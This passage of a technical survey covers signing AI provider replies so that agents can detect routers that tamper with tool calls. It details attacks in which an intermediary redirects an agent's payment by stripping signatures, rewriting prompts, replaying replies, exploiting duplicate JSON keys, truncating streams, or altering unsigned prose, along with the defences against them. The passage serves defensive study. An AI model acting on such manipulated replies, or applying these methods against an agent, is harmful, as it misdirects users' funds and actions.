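But RFC 9421 leaves each application to decide which parts of a message to sign and what they mean. It doesn't define a header for the model's name, and it doesn't require signatures to cover the body or agents to reject unsigned replies. A verifier that accepted any valid signature could approve a reply in which the provider had signed only the status code. Providers and agent makers would first have to agree on stricter rules.

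Formatting is another obstacle because `Content-Digest` covers exact bytes, so verification fails if an honest router reorders the fields of a tool call. Luo and colleagues reject the standard for this reason and because it does not resist stripping. Flores objects that a streamed reply can be signed as a whole only after it ends. The signature would then have to travel in an HTTP trailer, which carries headers sent after the body and often does not reach the software that would verify it. Flores concedes that RFC 9421 would work for replies that aren't streamed, but prefers one construction for both.

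RFC 9421 does not specify how a verifier gets a key it can trust. The IETF draft *HTTP Signature Keys* (August 2026) defines a request header that carries public keys or references to them. This helps a server check a client, but an agent needs to check the provider. Adding such a header to replies would not be enough, because the key would still arrive through the router.

### Why an optional signature protects nobody

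Suppose a verifier checks signatures when it finds them and otherwise lets the reply through. Write *m* for the signed content, σ for the signature and *pk* for the provider's public key. The verifier's rule is:

accept if Vrfy<sub>pk</sub>(*m*, σ) = 1, or if σ is missing.

The router can always satisfy the second condition by deleting the signature, without breaking any cryptography. If it also changes "A" to "B" and forwards the rest, the agent pays B. The check would catch accidental damage and careless attackers, but any attacker who knows the rule can get past it, even if the provider signs every reply.

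The verifier needs one more piece of information, a policy *P* that equals 1 if this provider always signs:

accept if Vrfy<sub>pk</sub>(*m*, σ) = 1, or if σ is missing and *P* = 0.

With *P* = 1, stripping the signature leads to rejection. The policy must come from somewhere the router cannot change, or the router will set *P* to 0. In sign-c, a small program beside the agent, which Luo and colleagues call a shim, pins each route by storing the provider's key and policy before any traffic arrives. The shim then rejects a payment call with no signature, just as it rejects one with a forged signature.

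The router cannot forge a signature without the private key. If it claims that the provider has stopped signing, the shim still follows its stored policy. If it gets the reply from another provider, the signature will not match the pinned key. If it refuses to forward anything, the user will notice an outage. Luo and colleagues conclude that the router has no effective move left that would go unnoticed.

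That conclusion depends on how the provider handles repeated requests. A router could send the same request several times, collect several validly signed replies and choose which one to forward. The sign-c gateway, which signs on the provider's side, checks the session and turn numbers on incoming requests and rejects a replayed turn. This should prevent such selection if the gateway keeps a record of the turns it has answered. Flores doesn't require a provider to refuse a second request with the same identifier, so under AIRP a router could collect several replies and choose among them within the five-minute limit.

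Pinning also causes problems for honest routers. If OpenAI's service is down and the router falls back to Anthropic, a shim that accepts only OpenAI's key will reject the reply. To allow the fallback, the user has to decide in advance which other providers are acceptable and pin their keys too. If one of those providers doesn't sign, a dishonest router can label every altered reply as coming from that provider, which makes signatures optional again.

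### Getting the key and the policy past the router

DKIM publishes the signer's public key in DNS. A router that only forwards model requests has no control over DNS lookups, which the agent's computer normally sends to its internet provider or employer. But DNS answers are unsigned unless the domain uses an extension called DNSSEC, so anyone who controls the network path to the DNS server can forge them. A company that sells both model access and a virtual private network might control that path. Flores notes that an attacker who can strip a seal can often interfere with DNS too.

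AIRP therefore uses the register as well as DNS. The registrar signs the register, and the verifier checks that signature with a public key it obtained independently. If the DNS lookup fails, the verifier uses the policy in the register. If the two sources disagree, it applies "all". Someone who can only tamper with DNS can make genuine replies fail verification but cannot forge a seal.

The registrar itself is a risk. Under the first design, someone with only the registrar's signing key could have published a false entry with the provider's identifier and the attacker's own public keys. Flores first argued that the attacker would also need control of the provider's DNS, but the AIRP draft corrects this. AIRP adds a hash of the provider's keys to its DNS record, so a false entry no longer matches. This protection fails if the provider publishes no such hash or an attacker blocks the DNS lookup.

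The provider could also publish its key and policy at a fixed, well-known address on its website. The verifier fetches them over a direct TLS connection, and the site's certificate shows that they came from the provider's domain. Luo and colleagues propose this for any agent that can reach the provider directly. Their proposed standard would add a single response header for the signature. Verifiers would ignore the header until they had pinned the route.

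Many customers use a router because they can't reach the provider, so fetching its policy will fail. On the first attempt, the verifier can't distinguish a provider that doesn't sign from a blocked connection. If it accepts unsigned replies then, an attacker can disable the protection by blocking one web page. If it refuses them, the agent can't use any provider that doesn't publish a policy. A verifier that has already stored a policy can keep using it, and Flores recommends treating a sudden change from "all" to "none" as suspicious.

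Shipping the key and policy with the verifier avoids the first fetch. Luo and colleagues compare this to HSTS preloading, in which browsers come with a built-in list of websites that they must contact only over encrypted connections, so an attacker cannot trick the browser into an unencrypted first visit. A shim with a built-in list protects the payment in the same way, even if all the customer's traffic passes through the router. However, the customer then depends on the source of the shim, and changing a key may require a software update.

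### Replacing a key and revoking a stolen one

A provider needs to change its signing keys from time to time, and DKIM's selectors make this easy. The domain publishes a new key under a new selector, starts signing with it, and removes the old key once mail signed with the old key has arrived. To revoke a key, the domain can leave the record in place with an empty key field. Copies of the old record can stay in DNS caches for a while, so revocation doesn't take effect everywhere at once.

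Flores distinguishes retired keys from stolen ones. Seals made before a key's retirement date remain valid, but if the provider reports the key as compromised, every seal made with it fails, however old, because a thief can write any date into a forged seal. Each copy of the register also expires, with a recommended lifetime of one hour. A verifier that cannot get a fresh copy must treat replies as unverified. Otherwise, a router could keep a stolen key in use indefinitely by blocking updates.

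Retroactive revocation complicates later disputes. Suppose a provider signs an order to pay B and later finds the record embarrassing. It could report the key as compromised, and an auditor would be unable to tell whether the key had really been stolen. Flores advises verifiers to keep the result of the original check and the copy of the register they used. A public log of all past registers would be stronger evidence, but Flores leaves it to future work.

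A key built into a shim is harder to replace. A shim that hasn't been updated will reject every genuine reply once the provider stops using the key, and if the key is stolen, it will accept forgeries from any router that has obtained it. The provider could include a spare key in advance, or build in a long-lived key used only to sign a short-lived list of working keys. AIRP's register uses the second approach, except that the registrar holds the long-lived key. Whoever holds the long-lived key, fresh lists have to reach the verifier, and an expired list must cause a rejection.

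### When the router also supplies the software

Pinning fails completely if the customer gets the verifier from the router. The router's operator can supply an installer that contains the operator's own public key under the provider's name, sets the policy to "none", or displays a reassuring message without checking anything. Signing the installer doesn't help if the customer also got the key that checks the signature from the operator. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that pinning moves the root of trust to the integrity of the installed shim.

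The verifier should therefore come from the provider, the agent's developer or another party independent of the router. Customers who cannot reach the provider's website most need a built-in key, but they also have the most difficulty getting a verifier from an independent source. Even an independent source could distribute a false verifier. The malicious LiteLLM versions came from the package index that developers normally use, and an attacker could publish a false verifier in the same way.

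Even a genuine verifier and its keys must be kept where the agent has no permission to change them, such as under a separate user account or on another machine. Suppose the agent uses two providers through the same router, and only one of them signs its replies. The router can alter an unsigned reply so that the agent runs a command that replaces the signing provider's pinned key with the router's own. The router can then forge the signed payment calls too.

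## Which parts of a reply should the signature cover?

A signature over every byte of a reply fails to verify if an honest router reorders the fields of a tool call. But an attacker can change anything the provider leaves unsigned. If the signature covers only the tool's name, for example, an attacker could change the recipient in a call to `transfer` and the call would still pass the check.

RFC 9421, the IETF standard for signing HTTP messages, says applications should sign as much of the message as possible and trust only the signed parts, because an attacker can alter anything outside the signature. It also says they should leave out whatever they expect intermediaries to rewrite. These two rules conflict in a model's reply, because a router may legitimately reformat the tool call, which is the part that most needs protection.

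### What canonical JSON can absorb

Canonicalization resolves part of the conflict. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a set of rules for writing any piece of JSON in exactly one way. The RFC is informational, so it is not an official internet standard, but several open-source implementations exist. Under its rules, software does the following:

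- removes the spaces and line breaks between elements
- sorts the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects
- keeps lists in their original order
- writes each number as JavaScript would, so that `100.0` and `1e2` both become `100`
- writes each character in a string in one fixed way, so that the code `\u0041` becomes `A`

A router could therefore deliver the payment's arguments in an odd form without breaking the signature:

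```
received:   { "to": "\u0041",  "amount": 1e2 }
canonical:  {"amount":100,"to":"A"}
```

Canonicalization is safe only if the verifier and the agent parse the JSON the same way. Suppose the router sends `{"amount":100,"to":"A","to":"B"}`. Many JSON parsers accept a repeated key and silently keep only one value. If the verifier's parser keeps the first and the agent's keeps the last, the verifier approves a payment to A and the agent pays B. Rundgren and colleagues forbid repeated keys and require software to check for them before it acts on the data.

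Long numbers create a similar risk. JCS stores numbers in a format that cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. The account number 9007199254740993 would round to 9007199254740992, so both would have the same canonical form and hash. An agent written in a language that reads such integers exactly, such as Python, could then pay a different account from the one the provider signed. The RFC excludes numbers that don't fit the format and recommends sending them as strings, but this protects the agent only if the verifier checks for such numbers.

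JCS also does not normalize the contents of strings. If a router's software reads the string `"055"` as a number and writes it back as `"55"`, the signature fails. The same happens if it adds milliseconds to a date or switches between two Unicode encodings of an accented letter. OpenAI's format stores a tool call's arguments as JSON text inside a string, so one extra space in that text changes the hash unless the signer and verifier first parse the string and canonicalize its contents.

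Translation between providers' formats is beyond JCS altogether. In simplified form, the same payment looks like this in the two most common formats:

```
Anthropic:  {"type":"tool_use", "id":"t1", "name":"transfer",
             "input":{"amount":100,"to":"A"}}

OpenAI:     {"type":"function", "id":"t1",
             "function":{"name":"transfer",
                         "arguments":"{\"amount\":100,\"to\":\"A\"}"}}
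```

An agent would make the same payment whether the reply labels the payment details `input` or `arguments`. But JCS doesn't treat the two names as equivalent, so the canonical forms differ, and a signature on one reply won't verify against the other.

A provider can still sign a whole reply in canonical form. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a preprint, proposes an extension to existing model interfaces that does this. The provider applies JCS to the entire JSON response, except the field that will hold the signature, and signs a hash of the result together with a hash of the request. The signature stays valid if fields are reordered, but not if any value changes, and honest routers do change values. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays and found that the returned model names mostly matched the requested ones but carried the prefixes that aggregators add. One such prefix would invalidate a signature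 over the whole reply, even if the payment call were unchanged.

### The fields that sign-c signs

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by signing only what the agent acts on. Sign-c reduces the reply to what they call its execution contract, written κ(*c*). The contract contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which tells the agent why the model stopped. For the payment, the contract is:

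```
tool calls:     1. id t1, transfer, {"amount":100,"to":"A"}
finish reason:  tool use
```

Because the contract lists every call in order, a router cannot add a second payment or swap two commands. A reply with no tool calls also has a contract, with an empty list. If the provider signs that too, the router cannot attach a payment to a reply in which the model refused to make one.

The gateway on the provider's side then builds a short record called the binding:

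*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the number of the turn within it, *q* is the request and H is a hash function. The gateway signs *b* to produce the signature σ. The shim knows the session and the turn, and it has kept a copy of the request it sent. It lets the agent run the call only if

Vrfy<sub>pk</sub>(*b*, σ) = 1 and *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*<sub>sent</sub>)), H(κ(*c*<sub>received</sub>))⟩.

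The first condition establishes that the provider signed this binding, and the second establishes that the binding describes this exchange. If the second fails, the shim identifies which part differs and reports a rewritten call, an altered request or a replayed turn.

The table below compares sign-c with two simpler signatures that cover the reply but not the request.

| What the router does | Signature over the reply's bytes | Signature over the reply in canonical JSON | sign-c |
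|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders the fields of the call | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Changes the recipient from A to B | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Changes a sentence of the prose | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Delivers last week's signed payment to A | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Rewrites the prompt to name B and forwards the genuine reply | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
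| Translates the reply into another provider's format | Rejected | Rejected | Not tested |

The signature should cover the session and turn as well as the request, to prevent replay. Suppose the user pays A the same amount every month, each time starting a new conversation with the same words. The requests are identical, so last month's reply would match this month's request hash. Only the session identifier distinguishes them, so the shim must never reuse one.

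Sign-c might also survive translation, because both formats contain everything in the contract. Canonicalization would have to treat Anthropic's and OpenAI's names for the finish reason as equal, and the router would have to preserve the call's identifier. Luo and colleagues describe the contract as format-independent, but they did not test it on translated replies.

### Why the request has to be part of the signature

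A router that cannot change the reply can still rewrite the prompt to name B and forward the provider's genuine signature on the resulting call. Request binding exposes this because the gateway hashes the request it received and the shim hashes the one it sent, so the two hashes differ. The IETF warns in RFC 9421 that a server should avoid signing parts of a request that an intermediary may have altered, because the client cannot then validate the signature. For an agent, however, the failed validation protects against acting on a reply to a rewritten prompt.

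The tool settings in a request matter as well as the prompt. Wu and colleagues sent relays requests that declared a tool but forbade the model to use it. Four of the 20 relays returned calls to it anyway, 30 in total, 24 of them from one relay. The official interfaces returned none, and neither did the relays when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had changed something, the upstream service had ignored the restriction, or a format conversion had produced the calls. A valid signature over the call would have ruled out a relay inventing it, and a matching request hash would have shown that the restriction reached the provider.

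Luo and colleagues don't fully specify how much of the request sign-c protects. They define the canonical form κ in terms of tool calls and a finish reason, which suits a reply, but they apply the same symbol to requests without listing what it keeps. If κ kept only the tool calls from earlier turns, the router could rewrite the user's prompt without changing the hash. For the defence to work as they describe, κ(*q*) has to include the messages, system instructions, tool descriptions and any limits on tool use.

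Sign-c also has the shim sign each outgoing request with its own key, so the gateway can reject an altered request before the model sees it. This matters for tools that run on the provider's servers, where an altered request could take effect before any reply reaches the shim. The agent's own tools don't need it, because the hash in the reply already stops the call. Signing requests requires the provider to know each customer's public key.

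Under strict request binding, a client would reject replies from any router that adds text to prompts, which some routers may do routinely. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official interface did for identical requests. The researchers consider a fixed surplus consistent with an added system prompt, but a relay could produce the same figures by misreporting its token counts. An agent's owner has good reason to want to know about added instructions, even if some are harmless, because they can matter a great deal. In an early pilot, removing one instruction about when to refuse coincided with a rise in Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. Guan lets the client choose how much of the request to bind.

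Hashing the request creates a small privacy risk. The same request always gives the same hash, so someone who obtains a signed record can hash likely requests until one matches. Guan recommends mixing a random nonce into the request hash, which makes this guessing impractical for anyone who does not know the nonce.

### Why a signature over the call alone is not enough

Luo and colleagues propose a standard response header, `X-Model-Signature`, which they describe as a signature over H(κ(*c*)). Taken literally, this leaves out the session, the turn and the request. It would stop a router from editing a signed call, but not from rewriting the prompt or replaying a signed payment from last week.

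The router could also get a signed call without altering the user's request. It could open its own account with the same provider, describe a `transfer` tool and ask the model to pay 100 to B. The provider would sign the resulting call with the key it uses for everyone, and the router could pass the call and signature to the user's agent. The identifier in the contract wouldn't prevent this, because the provider generates it and the agent has no expected value to compare it with. Anyone who can buy a reply could therefore get a valid signature on almost any call they can get the model to write.

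A model may refuse to write an obviously malicious command, but a payment to B looks ordinary, as does the one-line edit in Luo and colleagues' case study with Claude Code.

The request hash would repair the header, because the router could get a matching signature only by sending the provider the user's request unchanged, and the model would then answer the question the user asked. A nonce alone would not be enough, because the router could copy the agent's nonce into its own request.

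Luo and colleagues may have meant H(κ(*c*)) as shorthand, because the version of sign-c they built signs all four parts of *b*. A single response header could carry that signature just as easily. The agent would also have to send the session and turn numbers with its request. If the router removed or changed them, the provider would sign different values and the shim would reject the reply.

### What the tests of sign-c measured

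Luo and colleagues first varied how much of the reply the signature covered, using 439 pairs of genuine and altered replies from the APPS collection of programming problems. A signature that left out the field the agent executes caught none of the alterations. Including the prose caused every honest reply that a router had reformatted to be rejected. A signature over raw bytes failed if even one field changed position. Signing the execution contract was the only option that caught every alteration and rejected no honest reply.

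Much of this follows from how hashes work, so the sweep mainly confirms that the software behaves as designed. The result for prose also depends on the kind of reformatting. Reordering fields doesn't alter the text inside a string, so a signature like Guan's would still have been valid after that change, even if it covered the prose. The stronger argument for a narrow contract is that honest routers change other values, such as the model name.

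The team then tried sign-c on the altered replies from its earlier experiments. The shim rejected all 353 altered APPS replies and all 58 altered Django fixes, and it accepted the matching originals. It also accepted all 694 unaltered replies that it checked on AgentDojo. The true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.4%, and that bound assumes they occur at random. They probably don't, because the canonicalization either handles a particular kind of reformatting or fails on it every time. The variety of routers and formats in a test therefore matters more than the number of replies.

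Luo and colleagues write that the result covers reordered fields and changed whitespace on new-api, the open-source router they used. It does not cover the reassembly of streamed replies or conversion between providers' formats. Many agents stream their replies, and format conversion is one of the main reasons people install a router such as LiteLLM. The rate of false rejections for those uses is unknown.

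On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c cut the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence. On the Slack-based tasks, completion fell from 95.2% to 76.2%. Luo and colleagues don't explain the drop. One likely contributor is that the shim can discard an altered reply but cannot recover the original, so a router that keeps tampering can still stop the agent from finishing its work.

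The added delay is small:

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Encrypting the request | 0.29 ms |
| Signing at the gateway | 1.96 ms |
| Decrypting the reply | 0.13 ms |
| Verifying at the shim | 0.59 ms |
| Total | 2.97 ms |

The model took a median of 17,796 ms to answer, so sign-c added 0.0167%. The percentage is small partly because the replies were slow, but on a one-second reply it would still be about 0.3%. Signing the request as well adds roughly another 0.16 ms. Signing with Ed25519, sign-c's default algorithm, takes only 0.057 ms, so the gateway spends most of its time on other work, such as preparing the data. Encryption is optional, and without it the total falls to about 2.5 ms.

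No provider took part in these tests. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves, on the same router where they ran the attack. They argue that a provider's own signer would do identical work, which is plausible for the cryptography. But they didn't test how a provider would protect the key or sign millions of replies a day across many data centres. A signature from a gateway the provider doesn't run shows only that the reply passed through that gateway, so the agent's owner has to trust whoever runs it.

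### Unsigned prose in later turns

The signature leaves out the prose because the agent doesn't execute it. But the agent sends the prose back to the model with the next request, where it can influence the next tool call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to look up a bill and then pay it. In the first reply, the model writes "I'll open the bill from A" and calls a tool that reads the file. The router leaves the call unchanged but rewrites the sentence as "A has moved its account to B, so I'll pay B once I've opened the bill." The contract is intact, so the shim accepts the reply. The agent then sends the model the file's contents along with the altered sentence, which appears to be the model's earlier statement. If the model relies on that sentence and returns a call to pay B, the provider signs the call. The request hash also matches, because the shim and the gateway both hashed the altered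 history.

The success rate of this attack is unknown. Luo and colleagues list unsigned prose among sign-c's limits but report no test of such an attack. A model that reads a bill naming A may detect the contradiction, but the router can read the whole conversation and add its text when nothing contradicts it.

Other systems that sign only part of what a model reads have the same weakness. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose stored memories each carry an authentication code. Software outside the model discards any memory whose code is missing or wrong, but an attacker can still get false instructions to the model by presenting them as the output of a tool. The paper proposes applying the same check to every untrusted source of text.

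Altered prose can also mislead a user who approves actions. The model might write "This account number differs from last month's. Do you still want to pay?" and the router could replace that with "This is the usual monthly bill." The user would then approve a genuine signed call without seeing the warning.

Guan's signature protects the prose by covering the whole reply, but any legitimate change to the text then needs special handling. Sign-c's optional encryption layer also protects the prose, because the shim can detect changes to the encrypted message. But the router can then no longer filter content, convert formats or keep readable logs.

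A provider could also add a separate hash of the prose to the signed binding. If the call passed the check but the prose did not, the shim could run the call, warn the user and leave the altered text out of the next request. This would follow the IETF's suggestion in RFC 9421 that verifiers remove sensitive unsigned parts before processing a message. The model would lose some of its earlier explanations, and an agent that needs a person's approval would have to wait until that person had seen the warning.

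### When the agent runs code found in the text

Some agents find a block of code in the model's text and run it, without any structured tool call. The execution contract of such a reply contains only an empty list of calls and a finish reason, so the router could replace the entire program and sign-c in its current form would still accept the reply.

CaMeL, the defence that separates an agent's privileges, executes Python code. When Luo and colleagues adapted their attack to it, they inserted the harmful action as the first statement of that code. A signature over structured tool calls alone would not cover that statement.

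Luo and colleagues say that sign-c can be extended by adding the executed text to the contract. The cryptography would stay the same, but a program is harder to canonicalize than JSON. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong together, so the signer cannot simply remove whitespace. The safest choice is to sign the code exactly as the model wrote it, but then any router that changes a line ending invalidates the signature.

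To sign only part of a reply, the provider also has to know which text the agent will run. One agent might run only the first code block in a reply, while another runs every block marked as Python. If the agent runs text that the signature does not cover, the router can insert its own code there. A provider that does not know how its customers' agents read replies would have to sign all the text.

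The same applies to programs that make decisions based on a reply's text. A company's payment software might read a model's decision on each bill, such as `{"approved": false}`. If that decision arrives as ordinary text and not as a tool call, the contract doesn't cover it, and the router can change `false` to `true` without breaking the signature.

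## How can streamed or legitimately edited replies be verified?

Providers often send agents a reply in fragments while the model is still generating it. The provider cannot sign the whole reply until the last fragment is ready, so anything the agent does before then relies on unauthenticated data. AEX, the extension in which the provider signs a whole reply in canonical JSON, has a separate method for streams. It also lets gateways declare edits that would otherwise invalidate the provider's signature.

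### What the agent sees before the reply ends

In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, each fragment is a JSON object called a chunk. A stream quoted in the forum thread *Auto tool call streaming differentiation is unintuitive* begins with a chunk that names the tool `get_weather` but leaves its arguments empty, and the arguments follow as pieces of text. An agent making a payment would similarly receive the tool name `transfer` before the recipient. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* tells developers to join the argument pieces and parse the result only when the block containing the call closes.

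A streamed tool call may be incomplete. A request can limit the number of tokens in the reply, and Anthropic warns that generation can reach this limit partway through an argument. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread from the voice-agent company Vapi, a limit of 250 tokens cut off a call with nine arguments before its closing braces. The software parsed the incomplete text as an empty object. The customer's server rejected it, but a tool whose arguments were all optional would have accepted it.

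Some tools don't take JSON, so a cut-off call may not cause a parsing error. For example, OpenAI offers custom tools that take free text, such as a shell command. If the model writes `rm -r /home/ana/old-reports` and the stream stops after `/home/ana`, the agent receives a valid command that would delete Ana's whole home directory.

In a streamed reply, the reason the model stopped arrives only at the end. According to OpenAI's *Streaming events*, the finish reason is `tool_calls` if the model called a tool, `length` if it reached the token limit and `content_filter` if a filter removed content. In an example stream from Anthropic, a content block closes before the stop reason arrives. Software that runs a tool call as soon as its block closes therefore does so before it can check why the model stopped.

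### How AEX ties a stream to its request

A client turns on AEX by adding a field called `attestation` to its request. The verifier then computes a hash that stands for the request, which Guan calls the request commitment:

*r* = SHA-256(label, JCS(*B*, the fields of *R* that *B* selects, *N*))

Here *R* is the request without the `attestation` field, *B* is the binding mode and *N* is an optional nonce. The label is a fixed text that differs for each kind of hash, so nobody can substitute one kind for another. As in sign-c, the provider hashes the request it received and signs that hash, so a change to any field that the mode protects causes a mismatch.

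The client chooses one of three modes:

- `full` protects every field.
- `top_level_exclude` protects every field except those the client names, such as a tracking number that a gateway will add.
- `top_level_include` protects only the fields the client names, and it also records which of them the request did not contain.

The record of missing fields matters because a router can do harm by adding a setting. Suppose the client names `messages`, `tools` and `max_tokens` but sets no token limit, so the hashed data lists `max_tokens` as absent. If a router adds a limit of 20 tokens to cut the payment call short, the provider computes a different commitment and the verifier rejects the reply. If the client had named only `messages` and `tools`, the router could have added the limit without changing the commitment. The mode is also part of the hashed data, so the router cannot switch to a looser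 one.

A client can also mark the attestation as required, and a service that cannot supply one should then return an error. But the commitment does not cover that flag. A router can delete the whole `attestation` field. The provider will then return an ordinary unsigned reply, which the verifier still has to refuse.

### The payment in three fragments

Suppose the payment call arrives like this, leaving out the JSON around each piece:

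```
C1:  transfer   {"to":"A","amount":1
C2:             00
C3:             }                      finish reason: tool_calls
```

The provider hashes each fragment *C<sub>i</sub>* together with its position *i*:

*H<sub>i</sub>* = SHA-256(label, *i*, JCS(*C<sub>i</sub>*))

It then links the hashes into a chain that starts from the request:

chain<sub>0</sub> = SHA-256(label, *r*, *e*)

chain<sub>*i*</sub> = SHA-256(chain<sub>*i*−1</sub> || *H<sub>i</sub>*)

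The value *e* is the commitment to the request the service ran, and it equals *r* unless someone has declared an edit. After the last fragment, the provider signs chain<sub>3</sub> and attaches the signature to *C*<sub>3</sub>. Guan calls this signed statement the terminal attestation, although it doesn't require an enclave. One signature covers the whole stream, so the provider doesn't have to sign each fragment.

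The verifier builds the same chain from the fragments it receives. The table shows what happens if a router interferes.

| Router's change | Arguments the agent would assemble | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | `{"to":"A","amount":100}` | The chain matches |
| Deletes C2 | `{"to":"A","amount":1}` | The chain does not match |
| Sends C2 twice | `{"to":"A","amount":10000}` | The chain does not match |
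| Swaps C2 and C3 | `{"to":"A","amount":1}00` | The chain does not match, and the terminal attestation is not on the last fragment |
| Cuts the stream after C2 | `{"to":"A","amount":100` | No terminal attestation |
| Cuts the stream after C1 | `{"to":"A","amount":1` | No terminal attestation |

A JSON parser would reject the swapped version but accept the deletion and the duplicate. The router raises the payment from 100 to 10,000 by sending `00` twice, using only text the provider wrote. A strict parser would also reject the two cut-off versions, but some software repairs partial JSON by adding the missing brackets, which would turn the last row into a payment of 1.

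When the router deletes *C*<sub>2</sub>, the verifier hashes *C*<sub>3</sub> as the second fragment and gets

chain′<sub>2</sub> = SHA-256(chain<sub>1</sub> || SHA-256(label, 2, JCS(*C*<sub>3</sub>))).

The provider signed chain<sub>3</sub>, which it computed from different inputs. To make the two values equal, the router would have to find a collision in SHA-256.

Starting the chain from the request binds the stream to that request. Guan leaves the nonce optional, but an agent that makes payments should always send a fresh one, because otherwise a router could replay an old stream in response to an identical request.

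The chain breaks easily because it covers the fragments exactly as the provider divided them. If an honest router joins *C*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>3</sub>, the payment is the same but the chain no longer matches. By default, OpenAI also adds filler text to its chunks to even out their sizes, making it harder for an eavesdropper to learn from them. Agents don't need the filler, but a router that removed it would invalidate the signature.

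How a provider divides the stream should not affect sign-c, although Luo and colleagues did not test this. That makes sign-c simpler for an agent that waits for the complete call, but AEX can verify part of a stream before it finishes.

AEX does not yet cover tool calls from some of the newest models. Guan defines it only for interfaces compatible with Chat Completions, but OpenAI requires its Responses interface for tool calls from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Responses sends its own types of events, so someone would have to define which ones the chain covers.

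### Checkpoints and the verifier's verdicts

A provider can also sign the chain partway through. This signature, called a checkpoint, covers the number of fragments so far, *k*, and the value chain<sub>*k*</sub>. If *C*<sub>2</sub> carries a checkpoint, the verifier can confirm that the first two fragments are genuine before the third arrives.

Guan recommends eight states for a verifier to report but does not say how an agent should respond to each. The last column of this table is inferred from what the verifier knows in each state.

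| State | What the verifier knows | What the agent may safely do |
|---|---|---|
| `verified_complete` | Every check succeeded | Check the finish reason, then run the call within its usual limits |
| `verified_prefix` | A checkpoint is valid, and the stream has not finished | Display the verified text, but run nothing |
| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A checkpoint was valid, but no usable terminal attestation came | Keep the verified text for the record, run nothing and ask again |
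| `truncated_without_terminal` | Fragments came, but the stream ended with no valid terminal attestation | Discard the reply and ask again |
| `request_mismatch` | The signed request is not the one the agent sent | Reject the reply and find out what the router changed |
| `tampered` | A signature, the chain or the structure is wrong | Reject the reply and stop using the route |
| `key_unavailable` | The verifier could not obtain the right key | Run nothing until it has the key |
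| `unattested_or_out_of_scope` | The reply has no applicable attestation | Reject the reply if the agent asked for one |

A reply can be `verified_complete` even if the model didn't finish writing it. If the model reaches its token limit in the middle of a call, the provider can sign the stream as usual, and every fragment is genuine. Only the finish reason, `length`, shows that the call may be incomplete. An agent that accepted any verified reply could therefore still run the shortened `rm` command.

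A truncated stream might result from an attack or an ordinary dropped connection. OpenAI warns that an interrupted stream may not deliver the last chunk, which reports token usage. In Guan's example of a streamed reply, the terminal attestation is in that same chunk. The agent could therefore receive the whole payment call and its finish reason but no signature to check them with.

Retrying after a reply is cut off is safe only if the agent has run nothing from the first attempt. Retries also give the router some influence over the outcome. Suppose the model sometimes pays a new account immediately and sometimes asks the user to confirm first. The router can make immediate payment more likely by cutting off every reply that asks for confirmation, because each retry may produce a reply that doesn't. The agent should stop after a few failed attempts and tell the user.

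### Why acting on a verified prefix is still risky

Developers have a good reason to start tools early, because the user is waiting. *Conveyor* (2024) proposes starting a tool before the model has finished generating the tool's input. In one example, the model writes a Python script that produces an image, and the system begins executing the script while the model is still writing it.

A valid checkpoint shows the agent that the router did not write the early fragments, but it doesn't show what comes next. Guan does not require checkpoints to fall at the end of a tool call, so the provider could sign one after *C*<sub>1</sub>, when the amount is still 1.

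Waiting for a complete call is not always enough either. Suppose the supplier is due to receive the 100 tomorrow by standing order, and the user asks the agent to pay today instead. The model returns two calls:

```
1.  transfer(amount=100, to="A")
2.  cancel_standing_order(to="A")
```

The provider signs a checkpoint after the first call, and the agent pays immediately. The router then cuts the connection before the second call arrives, so the standing order stays in place and A receives the money twice. Every fragment the agent acted on was genuine. If the agent had waited for the terminal attestation, it would have detected the truncation and paid nothing.

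The agent can do some useful work in the meantime. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes interfaces that display a tool's arguments as they arrive, before the tool runs. *TomasuLLM* (2026) starts likely tool calls early but hides their effects until the agent issues the matching call and the software validates the result. A verifier could use the same pattern and release the effects only when it reports `verified_complete`. This would work for a calculation or an edit to a temporary copy of a file, but not for a bank transfer, because its effects can't be hidden. Even fetching a web page can leak information through the URL, so an agent shouldn't fetch one based on fragments that no checkpoint covers.

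### How a gateway declares its edits

A company may want its gateway to remove personal data from replies, add instructions to requests, or combine a stream into a single object. AEX lets the gateway sign a receipt for each change so the verifier can distinguish a declared edit from tampering.

Suppose the provider streams the payment reply, and its chain ends in the value *p*. The company's gateway waits for the whole stream, removes a customer's tax number from the prose and sends the agent one JSON object, whose hash is *g*. The agent receives these signed statements with it:

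```
origin output         provider signs:  request r  ->  p (stream)
output transform      gateway signs:   p (stream) ->  g (single object)
terminal attestation  gateway signs:   request r  ->  g (single object)
```

The verifier hashes the reply it received and gets *g*. It checks the signatures, makes sure each statement begins where the previous one ended, and confirms that it trusts both signers. It also compares the labels in brackets, because AEX hashes a stream and a single object differently. The verifier cannot recompute *p*, because it never sees the provider's original reply.

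Edits to requests work similarly. A gateway that adds company instructions signs a receipt linking *r* to *e*, the request after the edit. If several gateways make changes, their receipts must form an unbroken chain, and all must use the client's original binding mode and nonce. This gives the agent's owner a choice that sign-c's strict request binding does not offer. *AIR v1* (2026), an Internet-Draft for signed receipts, leaves such chains out of its first version.

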